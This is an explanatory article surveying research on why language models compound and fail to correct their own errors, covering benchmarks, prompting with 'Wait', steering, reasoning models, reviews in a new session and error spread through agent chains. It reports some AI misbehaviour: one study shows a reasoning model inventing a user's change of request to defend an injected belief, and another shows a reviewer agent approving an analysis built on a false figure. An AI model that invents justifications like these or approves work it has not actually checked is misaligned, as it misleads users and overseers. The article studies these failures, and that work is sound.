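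The benchmark has three sets of questions. The accuracies below are averages over 14 open models that don't reason before answering.

| Question set | Questions | Errors | Error in own reply | Error in user's message | Own reply, with "Wait" added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCLI5 | 286 | Wrong answers to trivial questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | One mistake that GPT-4.1 put into a worked solution to a school problem | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
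| PRM800K-SC | 448 | Real mistakes from solutions that language models wrote | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

The average blind spot was 64.5%, but models differed greatly. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B with its reasoning turned off corrected 0.4%. Larger commercial models had the problem too, with Claude Sonnet 4 averaging a blind spot of 41.4%.

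A knowledge gap can't explain these differences, since the same model reaches the right answer when the error is in the user's message. The model may fail to correct an error in its own reply because it treats the error as its own, or because "The answer is 3." looks like a finished reply, so the most likely next token is the one that ends it. A user's message, by contrast, always needs a response. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. The Gemma experiment suggests that authorship matters at least somewhat, because the model's bias towards its first answer disappeared when the researchers attributed that answer to another model.

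### Supplying the missing retraction

Zhang and colleagues' explanation assumes that retractions are rare in training data. Tsui checked this roughly for instruction tuning by counting words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on". In five ordinary tuning datasets, the median example contained none of these words, and at least 95% of examples contained no more than one. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. "However" often introduces something other than a correction, so real corrections must be even rarer in the ordinary datasets. The count doesn't cover pretraining.

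If the models can correct errors but seldom begin a correction, starting one for them should help. Tsui added the single word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, and the average blind spot fell by 89.3%, to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. With "Wait", DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost matching the 90.8% of R1, the reasoning model built on V3. Adding the word breaks the third link by starting the retraction for the model.

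But every answer in the benchmark was wrong, so the test can't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. Huang and colleagues had earlier found that models often changed correct answers to incorrect ones when they tried to correct themselves without outside help.

Training can make a model more likely to retract a wrong answer without being prompted. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that contained corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. The model improved on mathematics problems even though more than 98% of the examples weren't about mathematics, so it had probably learned a general habit rather than new facts.

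The percentage slightly overstates the improvement, because the blind spot is a ratio that also shrinks when the model gets worse at correcting errors in the user's message. On the school problems, accuracy with the error in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. Accuracy with the error in the model's own reply still rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, which is a large improvement.

Developers can also reward corrections directly. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two such methods. SCoRe improves a model's corrections over several turns through reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own attempts. S²R trains a model to both verify and correct its work, using signals from the outcome and the steps.

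Tsui's third intervention changes the network's internal activity while it runs. Tsui recorded this activity at the last token of each error, both with the error in the model's reply and with it in the user's message, and calculated the average difference. Shifting the activity towards its state when the error is in the user's message raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the school problems from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%. Shifts of the same size in a random direction had almost no effect.

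This is good evidence that the network's representation of who is speaking affects whether it corrects an error. Steering therefore weakens the second link, the influence of the context, but doesn't remove it, since accuracy was 65.2% when the error actually was in the user's message. On the trivial questions, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 48.6% with stronger steering, then fell to 27.3% at the strongest setting. Adding "Wait" barely shifted the network's activity in the steering direction, so it must work mostly in some other way.

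### The seahorse emoji

A model can retract one claim after another without correcting the error behind them. In 2025, people found that several chatbots gave confused answers when asked whether there is a seahorse emoji. There isn't one, although many people remember it. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes the researcher Theia Vogel's suggestion that models learned from people that the emoji exists, or inferred it from the many other sea animal emojis.

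Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire* quotes a reply in which ChatGPT said there was an official seahorse emoji and gave a unicorn. It then wrote "oops, no wait, that's unicorn" and offered a dragon. Claude Sonnet 4 also said the emoji exists, gave a unicorn and then a wave, and corrected itself each time. It then apologised for the confusion and repeated that the emoji exists.

According to Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, the network combines its representations of "seahorse" and "emoji", much as it would for an emoji that exists. But there is no token for the result, so the model outputs the closest one, such as a fish emoji. Once that emoji is in the context, the model can recognise it as a fish.

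In these replies, the models withdrew their follow-on claims but kept the original error, "Yes", which committed them to producing another emoji. Similarly, a model that noticed that 13 × 745 isn't 9677 but still believed that 9677 wasn't prime could propose one false factor after another.

Tangermann attributes the behaviour to a desire to please the user. That explanation seems unnecessary, since the question didn't favour either answer. The loop isn't inevitable. According to heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, Gemini and Meta AI gave the right answer without looping, and GPT-5 eventually reached it too.

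### Errors that models make on their own

The main figures from Self-Correction Bench come from errors that someone else put into the model's reply. Tsui also tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected. These errors came from two existing collections, covering mathematics and factual questions. When Tsui presented the errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the collection.

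The samples contained between 76 and 274 errors, so the individual figures are uncertain. For example, one was 5.3%, give or take 5.1 points. The results were a little better without the hardest competition problems, at 10.5% to 12.5% on one of the collections. But even if a remedy made these models treat their own errors exactly like a user's, they would leave roughly nine in ten uncorrected.

This result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' average recognition rates of 67% to 94% because the studies used different errors and tests.

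The recognition test asked about a single claim that the researchers had picked out. GPT-4, for example, only had to reject the claim that there was a flight from City K to City G. In Tsui's test, the model had to find the mistake in a whole answer by itself and then reach the right final answer. To pass such a test on 9677, a model would have to reject 13 as a factor and also conclude that 9677 is prime.

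The errors were probably also harder to correct. A model that answers the prime question immediately hasn't tried to work it out, so it can easily do better on a second look. Many of Tsui's natural errors came from mathematics problems where the model had already written out its reasoning and still gone wrong, and showing it the same reasoning again doesn't supply the skill it lacked.

Tsui therefore treats 4.3% to 10.8% as a minimum for the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. In the other cases, the model may have lacked the knowledge, or it may have noticed the error but failed to find the right answer. A few successes may also have been lucky second attempts. GPT-4 was much stronger than these three models, but stronger models won't necessarily catch a larger share of their errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports Li's 2026 finding that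 weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate, because the errors that stronger models still make are deeper.

The recognition rates from 2023 are therefore evidence that snowballing happens on questions designed to cause it, but little evidence of what share of everyday errors a model could have avoided with what it already knew. Tsui's results suggest this share may be low for small models.

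### Whether reasoning models recover

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own reply. They also often began the correction themselves. After an error in a school problem, the first word from the open reasoning model QwQ-32B was "Wait" 72.5% of the time. These models can delay committing to an answer and can retract what they have written, so they can break both the first and third links.

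von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested this on nine open reasoning models. They took 600 mathematics problems that all the models had solved, cut each model's reasoning off at one of five points, and put in a disruption such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. The model then continued eight times. The researchers counted it as robust if at least five of the eight attempts reached the right answer.

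Most of the models nearly always recovered when their reasoning was disrupted. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the weakest, and early disruptions did more damage than late ones. The two strongest models were still more than 99% accurate after up to five wrong steps, with some reasoning of their own after each one. For seven of the nine models, recovering from an invented fact made the reasoning 11% to 21% longer.

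Expressing doubt seems to help models recover. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning expressed doubt, and the share rose sharply after a disruption before returning to normal within about five sentences. When the researchers paraphrased the reasoning so far, they kept its content but removed much of the hedging, which cut the share of doubtful sentences to about 7%. The models continued in the same confident style, and their accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change, including those that introduced false statements.

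In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found much worse recovery. They took complete wrong solutions written by a small model, including the final answers, and placed them at the start of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Distill models. Accuracy dropped severely. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised it considerably, but to at most about half its normal level. Instructing the models to find and correct mistakes made almost no difference.

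The size of the error probably explains this contrast. Differences between the models can't, because both studies used R1-Distill models. von Recum and colleagues inserted one bad step into the model's own, mostly sound reasoning on a problem it was known to be able to solve. Yang and colleagues gave the model only a wrong solution that had already reached its conclusion. The second situation is closer to snowballing, where everything in the answer so far supports the wrong verdict.

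Yang and colleagues also found that the models were worse at judging whether a wrong solution was correct than at solving the problem from scratch. This is an exception to the rule that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Checking a long argument, unlike checking a single multiplication, can take as much work as writing a new one.

Models' natural reasoning also suggests that a bad start is hard to overcome. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) looked at questions that a model got right only some of the time, and found that when its first step was wrong, its final answer usually was too.

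A model can even use long reasoning to justify an error. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers asked a small reasoning model for a haiku about a quark while altering its internal activity to suggest antibiotics. The model noticed the conflict between the two topics but resolved it by inventing a correction from the user. It wrote in its reasoning that the user had first asked about a quark and then changed the topic to antibiotics, and then produced a haiku about antibiotics.

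### Whether written checks change the answer

Reasoning models often continue after they have found an answer, apparently to check it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests. They identified each possible answer a model reached within a solution and compared it with the next. More than 90% of the checks left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

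Checking after the first answer took up between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Because only wrong first answers can be corrected, a small gain in accuracy can mean that checking fixes a larger share of the errors. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, a gain of 3 points means that checking fixes at least 15% of its wrong answers. The study also measured only what happened after a complete answer, so it left out corrections that a model makes partway through its working, which is when the models in the experiment by von Recum and colleagues recovered.

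Kang and colleagues then tuned two ordinary models on reasoning that stopped at the first answer or continued through up to six answers. Models trained on the most checking were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the least. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from corrections. So training on examples of checking can help mainly by making errors less common, rather than by teaching the model to fix them. But these examples all ended in the right answer and repeated it several times, so they may not have taught the models much about taking back a wrong one.

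A change of approach partway through the reasoning is also a poor sign that a model has corrected an error. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found such changes in only 6.31% of more than a million pieces of reasoning from small models trained for the study. Accuracy was usually lower when the model changed its approach. The change may not have caused the errors, since a model is more likely to change its approach when it is struggling.

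Prompting a model to reconsider was more useful when the model was uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty by how widely each model spread its probability over possible next tokens, and had the model try again when uncertainty was high. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.41 points. Retrying only uncertain answers should also make the model less likely to change correct ones, which is the main risk of adding "Wait" everywhere.

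However, gains from a second attempt can be misleading. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found that most large improvements from self-correction in models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters disappeared once the researchers separated changes in the answer from changes in its format. In many cases, the second reply only reformatted the answer so that the scoring software could read it.

### Removing the answer from the context

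A new session breaks the second link completely, because the steps that led to the model's answer are no longer in its context. The recognition test uses a new session, but it relies on someone choosing which claim to ask about, and in a practical review that means finding the error first.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model produced 30 pieces of work in Korean (ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts). Each contained five planted errors. Song compared four kinds of review, running each three times. The F1 score below combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of planted errors that the review found.

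| Review | What the reviewer could see | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New session | Only the finished work | 28.6% |
| Same session, once | The whole conversation | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original request | The request and the finished work | 23.8% |
| Same session, twice | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

The new session was clearly better than a second review in the same session, but not significantly better than a single review in the same session. In the first version of the paper, Song claimed a wider advantage, which came from one of the three runs. In the revised version, Song also excluded one run of the single same-session review because its records could not be verified. With that run included, the new session would have been significantly better than all three alternatives.

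Even the remaining result is uncertain, because the new-session reviews were in English and the original-session reviews were in Korean. The safest practical lesson is Song's conclusion that a second review should be done in a new session.

No method found many of the errors. The new session caught 27% of them, and more than two-thirds of the problems it reported didn't match a planted error. Removing the context removes the pressure to agree with an earlier answer, but the reviewer still has to work out where the errors are. Reasoning models may be better at this. von Recum and colleagues report that GPT-4 found the first wrong step in 44% of faulty arithmetic solutions, compared with 91% for OpenAI's o3.

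Another way to break the second link is to delete an error as soon as it appears. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), separate software checks the steps of a mathematical solution while the model writes them. When the software finds a mistake, it removes the faulty text and gives the model feedback before the model continues. On 2,700 problems, this improved the accuracy of all three open models tested and made answers only 6% to 7% longer on average. The software deleted between 1.4 and 15.6 tokens on average, so the model had little time to build on a mistake.

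The method works only when the software can check the step. The software could reject 13 × 745 = 9677 as soon as GPT-4 wrote it, but it could not verify that John P. Hale's alma mater was Bowdoin.

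## How far one error spreads: long answers, conversations and chains of agents

A long answer gives a model many chances to make a mistake. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, its chance of completing *t* steps without a mistake is *p*ᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, that chance is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task that a model can finish with a given success rate *s*:

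*number of steps* ≈ ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete about 69 steps before its chance of a perfect run falls to one half. At 99.9%, it can complete about 693. In one test, models had to look up and add a series of numbers in a single reply. When GPT-5 reasoned first, it could handle 2,176 steps with a success rate of at least 80%, which would require about 99.99% accuracy per step if accuracy stayed constant.

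The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. The researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

Errors can compound in this way without snowballing, where one error raises the chance of the next. Snowballing doesn't change the chance of a perfect answer, because it can only begin after the first mistake. Suppose a model makes a mistake 1% of the time after a correct step, but 50% of the time after another mistake. It will still complete 100 steps perfectly 37% of the time. But it will make about two mistakes on average, compared with one if the rate stayed at 1%, and they will tend to come in runs.

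Runs of false claims can also occur without snowballing. Suppose a model makes the same number of claims about a famous person and an obscure one, and 10% of its claims about the first and 90% of its claims about the second are false. Even if no error affects the next claim, when the two answers are pooled, 82% of claims that follow a false one will be false, compared with 18% of those that follow a true one. Researchers therefore have to compare claims within the same answer, or plant an error and see what changes.

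### Exposure bias

Older work on exposure bias raised the same concern. Models train on human text but generate by continuing their own, so a mistake puts the model in a context unlike those it trained on, where it is more likely to make another.

Two proposals from 2015 address this problem by changing how models are trained. Samy Bengio and colleagues suggested scheduled sampling, which replaces some real tokens with the model's own predictions during training. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which Sinha and colleagues describe as teaching a model to correct its earlier mistakes instead of adding to them.

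Zhang and colleagues explain snowballing mainly by pressure to stay consistent with the first answer, whereas exposure bias would explain it by the model's unfamiliarity with the context. But "No" followed by a reason is a very familiar pattern, and a model that invents a factor to support its "No" is following that pattern closely. An unfamiliar context should also make all kinds of later mistakes more likely, while pressure to stay consistent should mainly affect claims that bear on the first error.

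### A false first sentence

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found little sign that errors spread through ordinary biographies. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people at five lengths, from 100 to 500 words. Software split each biography into short factual statements and checked each statement against Wikipedia, then against Google results if Wikipedia didn't support it. Precision, the share of statements the sources supported, fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500.

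To see whether errors clustered, the researchers marked each true statement 0 and each false one 1, and calculated the correlation between neighbours within each biography:

*r* = Σ(*x*ₜ − *x̄*)(*x*ₜ₊₁ − *x̄*) / Σ(*x*ₜ − *x̄*)²

Here *x̄* is the share of false statements in that biography, so the measure largely corrects for the difference between famous and obscure people. The correlation was about 0.1 for adjacent statements and close to zero for statements further apart.

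A correlation as small as 0.1 matters more when errors are rare. If 9% of statements are false, a statement is false about 18% of the time after a false one and 8% of the time after a true one. Some of this difference probably doesn't come from one error causing another, since the software can split a single wrong sentence into several false statements.

The researchers then altered the first sentence to test for a causal effect. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943 and let GPT-4o continue.

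| Part of the biography | Precision with the original first sentence | Precision with the altered first sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First sentence | 97.08% | 82.95% |
| Second sentence | 92.01% | 91.50% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.79% | 91.17% |

The false birth date led to almost no further errors, but it was an easy test. Very little in an actor's biography depends on his exact date of birth, so GPT-4o could write the rest without supporting or contradicting the false date. If the altered sentence had called Ford a novelist, the model would have had to invent novels or contradict that sentence.

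Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall in precision mostly to the model running out of reliable facts. It uses those first, then turns to doubtful ones to fill more space. They tested this by comparing 400 words on one topic, such as a person's career, with 200 words on each of two topics. Covering two topics raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points.

The length of the context made little difference. A 200-word section on someone's career was about 92.5% accurate after 100 words on their early life, and 92.3% accurate after about 400. The longer opening presumably contained more false statements, so this is also mild evidence that errors don't spread from one topic to another.

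Running out of facts doesn't explain every error, however. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he was chief justice of Andhra Pradesh from February 2010. In a 200-word version, it dated his appointment to 2009, which the researchers mark as unsupported. GPT-4o had not run out of facts about the appointment, since it gave a different date in the shorter version.

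### Mistakes in a running total

Sinha and colleagues found a much stronger effect in a simple arithmetic task. They gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user named a word, and the model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. The models answered without reasoning first.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested here, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes weren't counted again.

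To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong totals. At turn 100, accuracy was lower than at the start even when the whole history was correct, so the length of the conversation explained part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy also fell when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest a link with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A model that is good at following examples may also repeat the errors in its own earlier answers.

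Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context. Reinforcement learning may also have helped, by training them to get the right result instead of writing the most likely continuation. Ordinary step-by-step prompting did not remove the effect in models without this training.

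Non-reasoning models did better when shown only their most recent turns, because this removes many of the old mistakes. Asking the Gemma models to recheck their previous total improved their accuracy at first, but they used up their context sooner and then got worse. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made new mistakes while doing it.

A single error can also persist without causing any new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a long series of records and number each one. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding 1 to the wrong count and never corrected it. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps,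 again in all 20 runs.

All of those later numbers were false, but the model was still adding 1 correctly. Under the scoring rule for the running total, it would have made no new mistakes.

### One false claim after another

Chakrabarti looked for self-conditioning in factual writing. Qwen3 models wrote long answers on many topics, without reasoning first, and Claude checked each claim by searching the web. To reduce the effect of topic difficulty, the main comparison uses only answers with both true and false claims.

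| Model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Relative risk | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Relative risk is the share of claims that are false after a false claim, divided by the share that are false after a true one. (The published ratios use unrounded figures.)

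Topic difficulty matters, because the relative risks are higher, from 1.28 to 2.85, when the comparison includes all answers. Restricting it to mixed answers only partly removes the problem. An answer with one false claim in ten and an answer with nine in ten are both mixed, and pooling them will still make errors seem to cluster.

An intervention gives better evidence of cause and effect. Chakrabarti ran a stronger model alongside the one writing the answer and compared the probabilities they gave to each possible next token *x*. The disagreement about a token is

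*δ*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − log *p*ₛ(*x*)

where *p* comes from the writing model and *p*ₛ from the stronger one. When the stronger model favoured a token that the writing model had badly underrated, the software briefly replaced the writing model's probabilities with

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) exp(−*λ*(*δ*(*x*) − *μ*)² + *νδ*(*x*))

Here *μ* is the average disagreement, *λ* controls the strength of the change, and *ν* keeps the average where it was. The formula makes tokens less likely when the disagreement about them is far from the average. Chakrabarti wanted to reduce the spread of the disagreement without simply moving the writing model towards the stronger model's answers.

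The share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models from three families. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. On four of the six models, changes in the opposite direction had little effect or made things worse, so disturbing the text probably doesn't explain the improvement there on its own.

These figures probably overstate what the method would achieve in general. Chakrabarti reports the best of several settings for each model, chosen after seeing the results, and four of the models were tested on only about 20 answers each. Because the software intervened 16 to 48 times per answer on average, the experiment shows that better word choices reduce false claims, but not that preventing one false claim prevents the next.

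A second version of the experiment comes closer to testing this. Chakrabarti took pairs of consecutive false claims and changed the probabilities only between them, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. But because the pairs were chosen for being false, every second claim in the comparison group was false. Generating the same text again at random would have made some of them true even without changing the probabilities.

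In Qwen3-8B's mixed answers, only 50% of the claims after a false one were also false, while 61% to 67% of the second claims were still false after the intervention. The chosen topics may have been harder than average, but these figures don't show that the intervention did better than another random draw.

Chakrabarti also found that a common warning sign was weaker for later errors. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same prompt vary in meaning. The theory is that an invented fact will change from one answer to the next. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for those that started a run. The false claims that followed another were also nearly four times as common.

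Chakrabarti concludes that models become confident again after committing to an error, but there may be a simpler explanation. The software compared each claim with 25 other answers and recorded whether each answer supported it, contradicted it or was neutral. If a claim concerns a detail that none of the other answers mentions, they will all be neutral and the entropy will be zero. Later claims in a long answer may more often concern such details.

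### Whether larger models snowball faster

Chakrabarti concludes that larger models snowball faster, partly because the relative risk rises from 1.08 for the smallest model in the table above to 1.71 for the largest. But the smallest model's relative risk has a low upper limit because the model often makes false claims even after true ones. If 74% of its claims after a true one are false, its relative risk can't exceed 1/0.74, or 1.35, even if every claim after an error is false.

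In percentage points, the effect is almost the same for the three larger models, at 20 or 21. The relative risk also rises less regularly with greedy decoding. On a small set of 32 prompts, it was 1.43, 2.05, 2.14, 1.66 and 1.79 for models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

"Degradation" is the rise in the share of false claims from the beginning of an answer to the end, relative to the starting share. In the paper, it grows with model size, most strikingly on biographies, where it is 39 times as high for Qwen3-32B as for Qwen3-1.7B. The table gives the fitted starting rates and the other figures derived from them.

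| Model | False at the start | False at the end | Rise in points | Relative rise | Odds of a false claim multiply by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 97.0% | 98.6% | 1.6 | 1.6% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 95.3% | 5.2 | 5.8% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.5% | 92.2% | 25.7 | 38.7% | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 69.2% | 26.8 | 63.2% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.8% | 35.9% | 20.1 | 127.2% | 3.0 |
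| Qwen3-32B | 13.8% | 45.5% | 31.7 | 229.6% | 5.2 |

Qwen3-1.7B starts with 90% of its claims false, so that share could rise by at most 11% in relative terms. Qwen3-32B starts at 14% and has far more room to rise. Its relative rise is about 39 times that of Qwen3-1.7B, but its rise in percentage points is only about 6 times as large. The odds (the number of false claims for each true one) are less sensitive to the starting level, and they rise most for the 4-billion-parameter model.

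The other model families don't show a clear pattern either. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the relative rise on biographies grew from 35% to 174%, but the rise in percentage points fell from about 24 to 18. The larger of two OLMo models had the smaller relative rise, although its figure is very uncertain.

A model that runs out of facts it knows would also make more false claims later in an answer, so such a rise does not measure snowballing. The rise could easily be steeper in a larger model, which has more reliable facts to use up before it starts guessing.

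The evidence that larger models snowball faster is weak. Readers would still be much better off with the larger model, because even at the end of a biography, Qwen3-32B's claims were false about half as often as Qwen3-1.7B's at the beginning. But size alone doesn't seem to prevent snowballing, because the largest non-reasoning models in the running-total experiment still did worse after their own mistakes.

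### Why the studies reach different results

Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers report their results. For a series of true and false claims, the correlation between neighbouring claims is roughly the difference between the two percentages in the table of consecutive claims, or about 0.2 for Qwen3-8B and 0.1 for GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues call their figure weak and Chakrabarti describes a dominant failure mode, although the two figures differ only by a factor of about two. Part of the remaining gap may be due to topic difficulty, which the GPT-4o analysis controls for more fully.

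The results of the experiments with planted errors differ more, probably because the errors vary in how much they affect the rest of the text. A wrong birthday affects almost nothing else, while a wrong count determines every later count. If a model says that 9677 is not prime, it needs a factor to support the claim, but any factor it gives will be false because 9677 is prime.

Dependence doesn't explain the errors in the running total, though, because a model that wrongly writes 112 at turn 40 can still correctly add 31 at turn 41. The previous answers were probably harmful because the task repeats so exactly. A history of wrong totals is in effect a long list of worked examples with wrong answers. A biography doesn't repeat a single task in this way, so one false date gives the model little to imitate.

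Reasoning probably matters too. Neither GPT-4o nor the models in Chakrabarti's experiments reasoned before answering, and reasoning removed self-conditioning in the running-total task. No one in these studies tested whether it also does so in biographies. It might help less there, because a model can recalculate a sum from the numbers in its context but can't work out an obscure date by thinking for longer.

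### Conversations about images

In a conversation, an error in one reply becomes part of the context for the next. Researchers have mostly studied this with models that answer questions about images, since the answers can be checked against the image. Zhong and colleagues' 2024 benchmark had only two turns, a description of the image and then a question about it. Jiang and colleagues extended the conversation to six turns.

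In their first two turns, the user asks about objects and details in the image. In the third, the user assumes something false, for example by asking why an object that isn't there is running. In the fourth, the user refers to the false detail with a word such as "it", and in the fifth asks the model to draw a conclusion from that detail. In the sixth, the user tells the model to look closely at the image again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 11 models.

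| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.4 | 31.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.0 | 33.3 | 57.0 | 26.7 | 9.4 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 35.0 | 51.0 | 24.3 | 10.6 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 39.0 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 77.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1 | 37.5 | 61.3 | 59.5 | 65.2 | 76.4 |

Qwen3-VL-32B answered correctly in 57% of conversations when the false detail first appeared, but in only 9% two turns later. So in almost half of the conversations, it handled the false premise correctly at first but went wrong later. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 stayed much more accurate.

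Accuracy rose again for every model in the table once the user told it to look at the image. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the conversation had suppressed what the models could see, rather than erased it. That is plausible, but the type of question also changes at each turn, so differences in difficulty probably explain some of the rise and fall. Accuracy had already dropped sharply at turn 2, before the explicit false premise, and four of the five models did better at turn 6 than at turn 1.

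Jiang and colleagues' remedy gives more weight to the image, partly by mixing in the answer the model would give without the conversation. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at turn 5 only from 3.15% to 3.50%. In their tests, Zhong and colleagues' earlier method reached 3.30%.

### Research agents

A research agent plans a series of searches, reads the results and writes a report. A false conclusion from an early search could misdirect the rest of the work. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) checked every visible step that six such agents took on 100 tasks. The researchers had chosen most of the tasks because two other agents hallucinated on them.

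In the five agents whose plans were visible, between 0.2% and 1.8% of planned actions were based on an earlier hallucination. Invented claims were far more common, at 10% to 15% of all claims across the six agents. The first figure leaves out false claims based on other false claims, so it understates how far errors spread.

Zhan and colleagues also used software to link later errors to the earlier ones they seemed to follow from. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain occurred in the first third of the work. The researchers conclude that early errors make later steps more vulnerable.

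But the first error in a chain has to come before the others. If errors occurred evenly throughout the work and the software linked pairs of them at random, the earlier error would fall in the first third of the work in 5/9 of pairs (about 56%). The observed figure is hardly higher. Checking early claims is still sensible, because more of the work depends on them.

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in other kinds of agent by reading annotated records of failed tasks. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, which asks general research questions, 33% on WebShop, a shopping simulation, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. In one case, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are rough and cover only failed runs, and an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it doesn't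 know what else to try.

### A chain of four agents

Singh and Pawar studied errors that pass from one agent to another in a chain of four. The first agent extracts figures from a company's filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes a report, and the fourth reviews it. Each agent after the first sees only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer can check whether the report is consistent but not whether it is true.

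In one example, a chain of agents analyzes Boeing's cost of goods sold. The first agent gives $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, the second uses that figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, and the third attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer then approves the analysis as sound.

In the experiment, software planted 346 errors in the first agent's output, changing most figures by 15% to 40%. GPT-4o then looked for suspicious claims at each stage without access to the filings, while a separate program compared the numbers with reference data.

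| Text after | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by the program | Errors found by either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First agent | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Second agent | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Third agent | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Neither method found the remaining 23.7% of the planted errors in the final report. Singh and Pawar write that these errors survived undetected, but some may have disappeared. If an agent leaves a wrong figure out of its summary, for example, the error can no longer be detected, but it does no harm. In a later experiment with a different model, only 60.7% of the planted errors were still present at the end when nobody checked for them.

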